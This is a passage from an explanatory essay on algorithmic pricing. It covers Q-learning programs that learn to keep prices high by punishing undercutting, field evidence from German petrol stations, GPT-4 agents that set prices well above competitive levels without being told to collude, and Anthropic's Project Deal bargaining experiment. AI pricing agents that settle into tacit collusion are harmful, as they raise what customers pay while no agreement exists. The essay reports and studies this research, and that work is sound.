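Here r is the profit just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum runs over the prices a′ that the program could charge next. α is again the learning rate, and γ, the discount factor for later profits, was 0.95. The programs sometimes tried random prices, but did so less often as they learned. They were not told to cooperate and could not send messages.

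The researchers measured the outcome with an index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms make as much profit as a monopoly would. Two programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. In the petrol example, an index of 0.85 would mean a profit of 142.50 euros a day. In one standard version of the experiment, the index was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

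To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. This kind of response makes undercutting unprofitable. The petrol station that undercuts gains 30 euros today but loses 50 euros tomorrow, when both stations charge low prices for a day. With γ at 0.95, that loss counts as 47.50 euros today.

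The two programs are cooperating successfully with each other. Baumann and colleagues needed a planner to bring about this kind of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The drivers who pay for it aren't players in the game, and neither program's reward includes their losses. Competition law mainly forbids agreements between firms, and the firms here didn't make one.

### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

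Other economists doubt that this result carries over to real markets. Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, and at one a minute, nearly a year.

The algorithm's design also affects prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned. The second group ended up charging much more competitive prices. Some of the high prices may therefore come from poor learning, since a program that rarely tries low prices may never discover what they would earn.

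A firm could avoid the long wait by training its program in a simulation, but the program would then face a rival that trained elsewhere. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that collusion consistently broke down when programs moved from training to a new market, because each had fitted its strategy to the rival it trained with. Self-play agents in Hanabi failed with unfamiliar partners for the same reason, but in a market the failure benefits customers. Restricting the strategies the programs could learn made the collusion survive the move.

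The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals, because they had no list of adopters. In places with just two stations, margins rose by 28% where both seemed to have adopted the software, but not where only one had. The increase began about a year after adoption.

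Stations without a nearby competitor saw no such rise. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped those stations too. The delay also fits programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other. But the researchers couldn't inspect the software, so they couldn't see what it had learned or confirm that it punished price cuts.

Language models may not need a long learning period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a market much like that of Calvano and colleagues. They told the models to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The models kept notes on their plans from round to round, and within a few hundred rounds they were charging well above the competitive price. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected prices. Adding a reminder that lower prices usually sell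 more units led to lower prices, though still not competitive ones. A shop owner could therefore unknowingly raise prices across a market with an innocent-looking instruction.

### Agents that haggled over real belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), language models bargained on behalf of real people, whereas pricing programs post an offer that customers take or leave. The company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. One employee's agent haggled in the style of a cowboy down on his luck. The agents then posted offers and closed deals in a chat channel, without being able to consult the employees.

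They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards. People rated the deals close to 4 on average, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of the four versions, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

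| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more with Opus |
| Price of the same item when Opus sells | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when Opus buys | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals, as rated by people with Opus | 4.05 |
| Fairness of deals, as rated by people with Haiku | 4.06 |

These differences matter because the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they started with higher asking prices.

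People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

These agents worked from prompts and didn't learn from the market. If a developer trained them on customer satisfaction, the difference between ratings of 4.05 and 4.06 would provide almost no training signal, even though one agent got clearly better prices. A developer could reward the price itself, but the agent would then have the same incentive as the rent negotiator that earns a point for every euro saved. Strangers with money at stake would also be a harder test, because these participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and one of them asked his agent to be nice because he would see the buyers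 at work.

Anthropic could compare the two models fairly because three of its four markets had no consequences. The consequences of the fourth were lasting, and one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day, but anyone who had already acted on the withdrawn version's advice could not undo what they had done. The flatmates can't negotiate the rent four times and keep the best result either, because after the first negotiation they will remember what everybody said.
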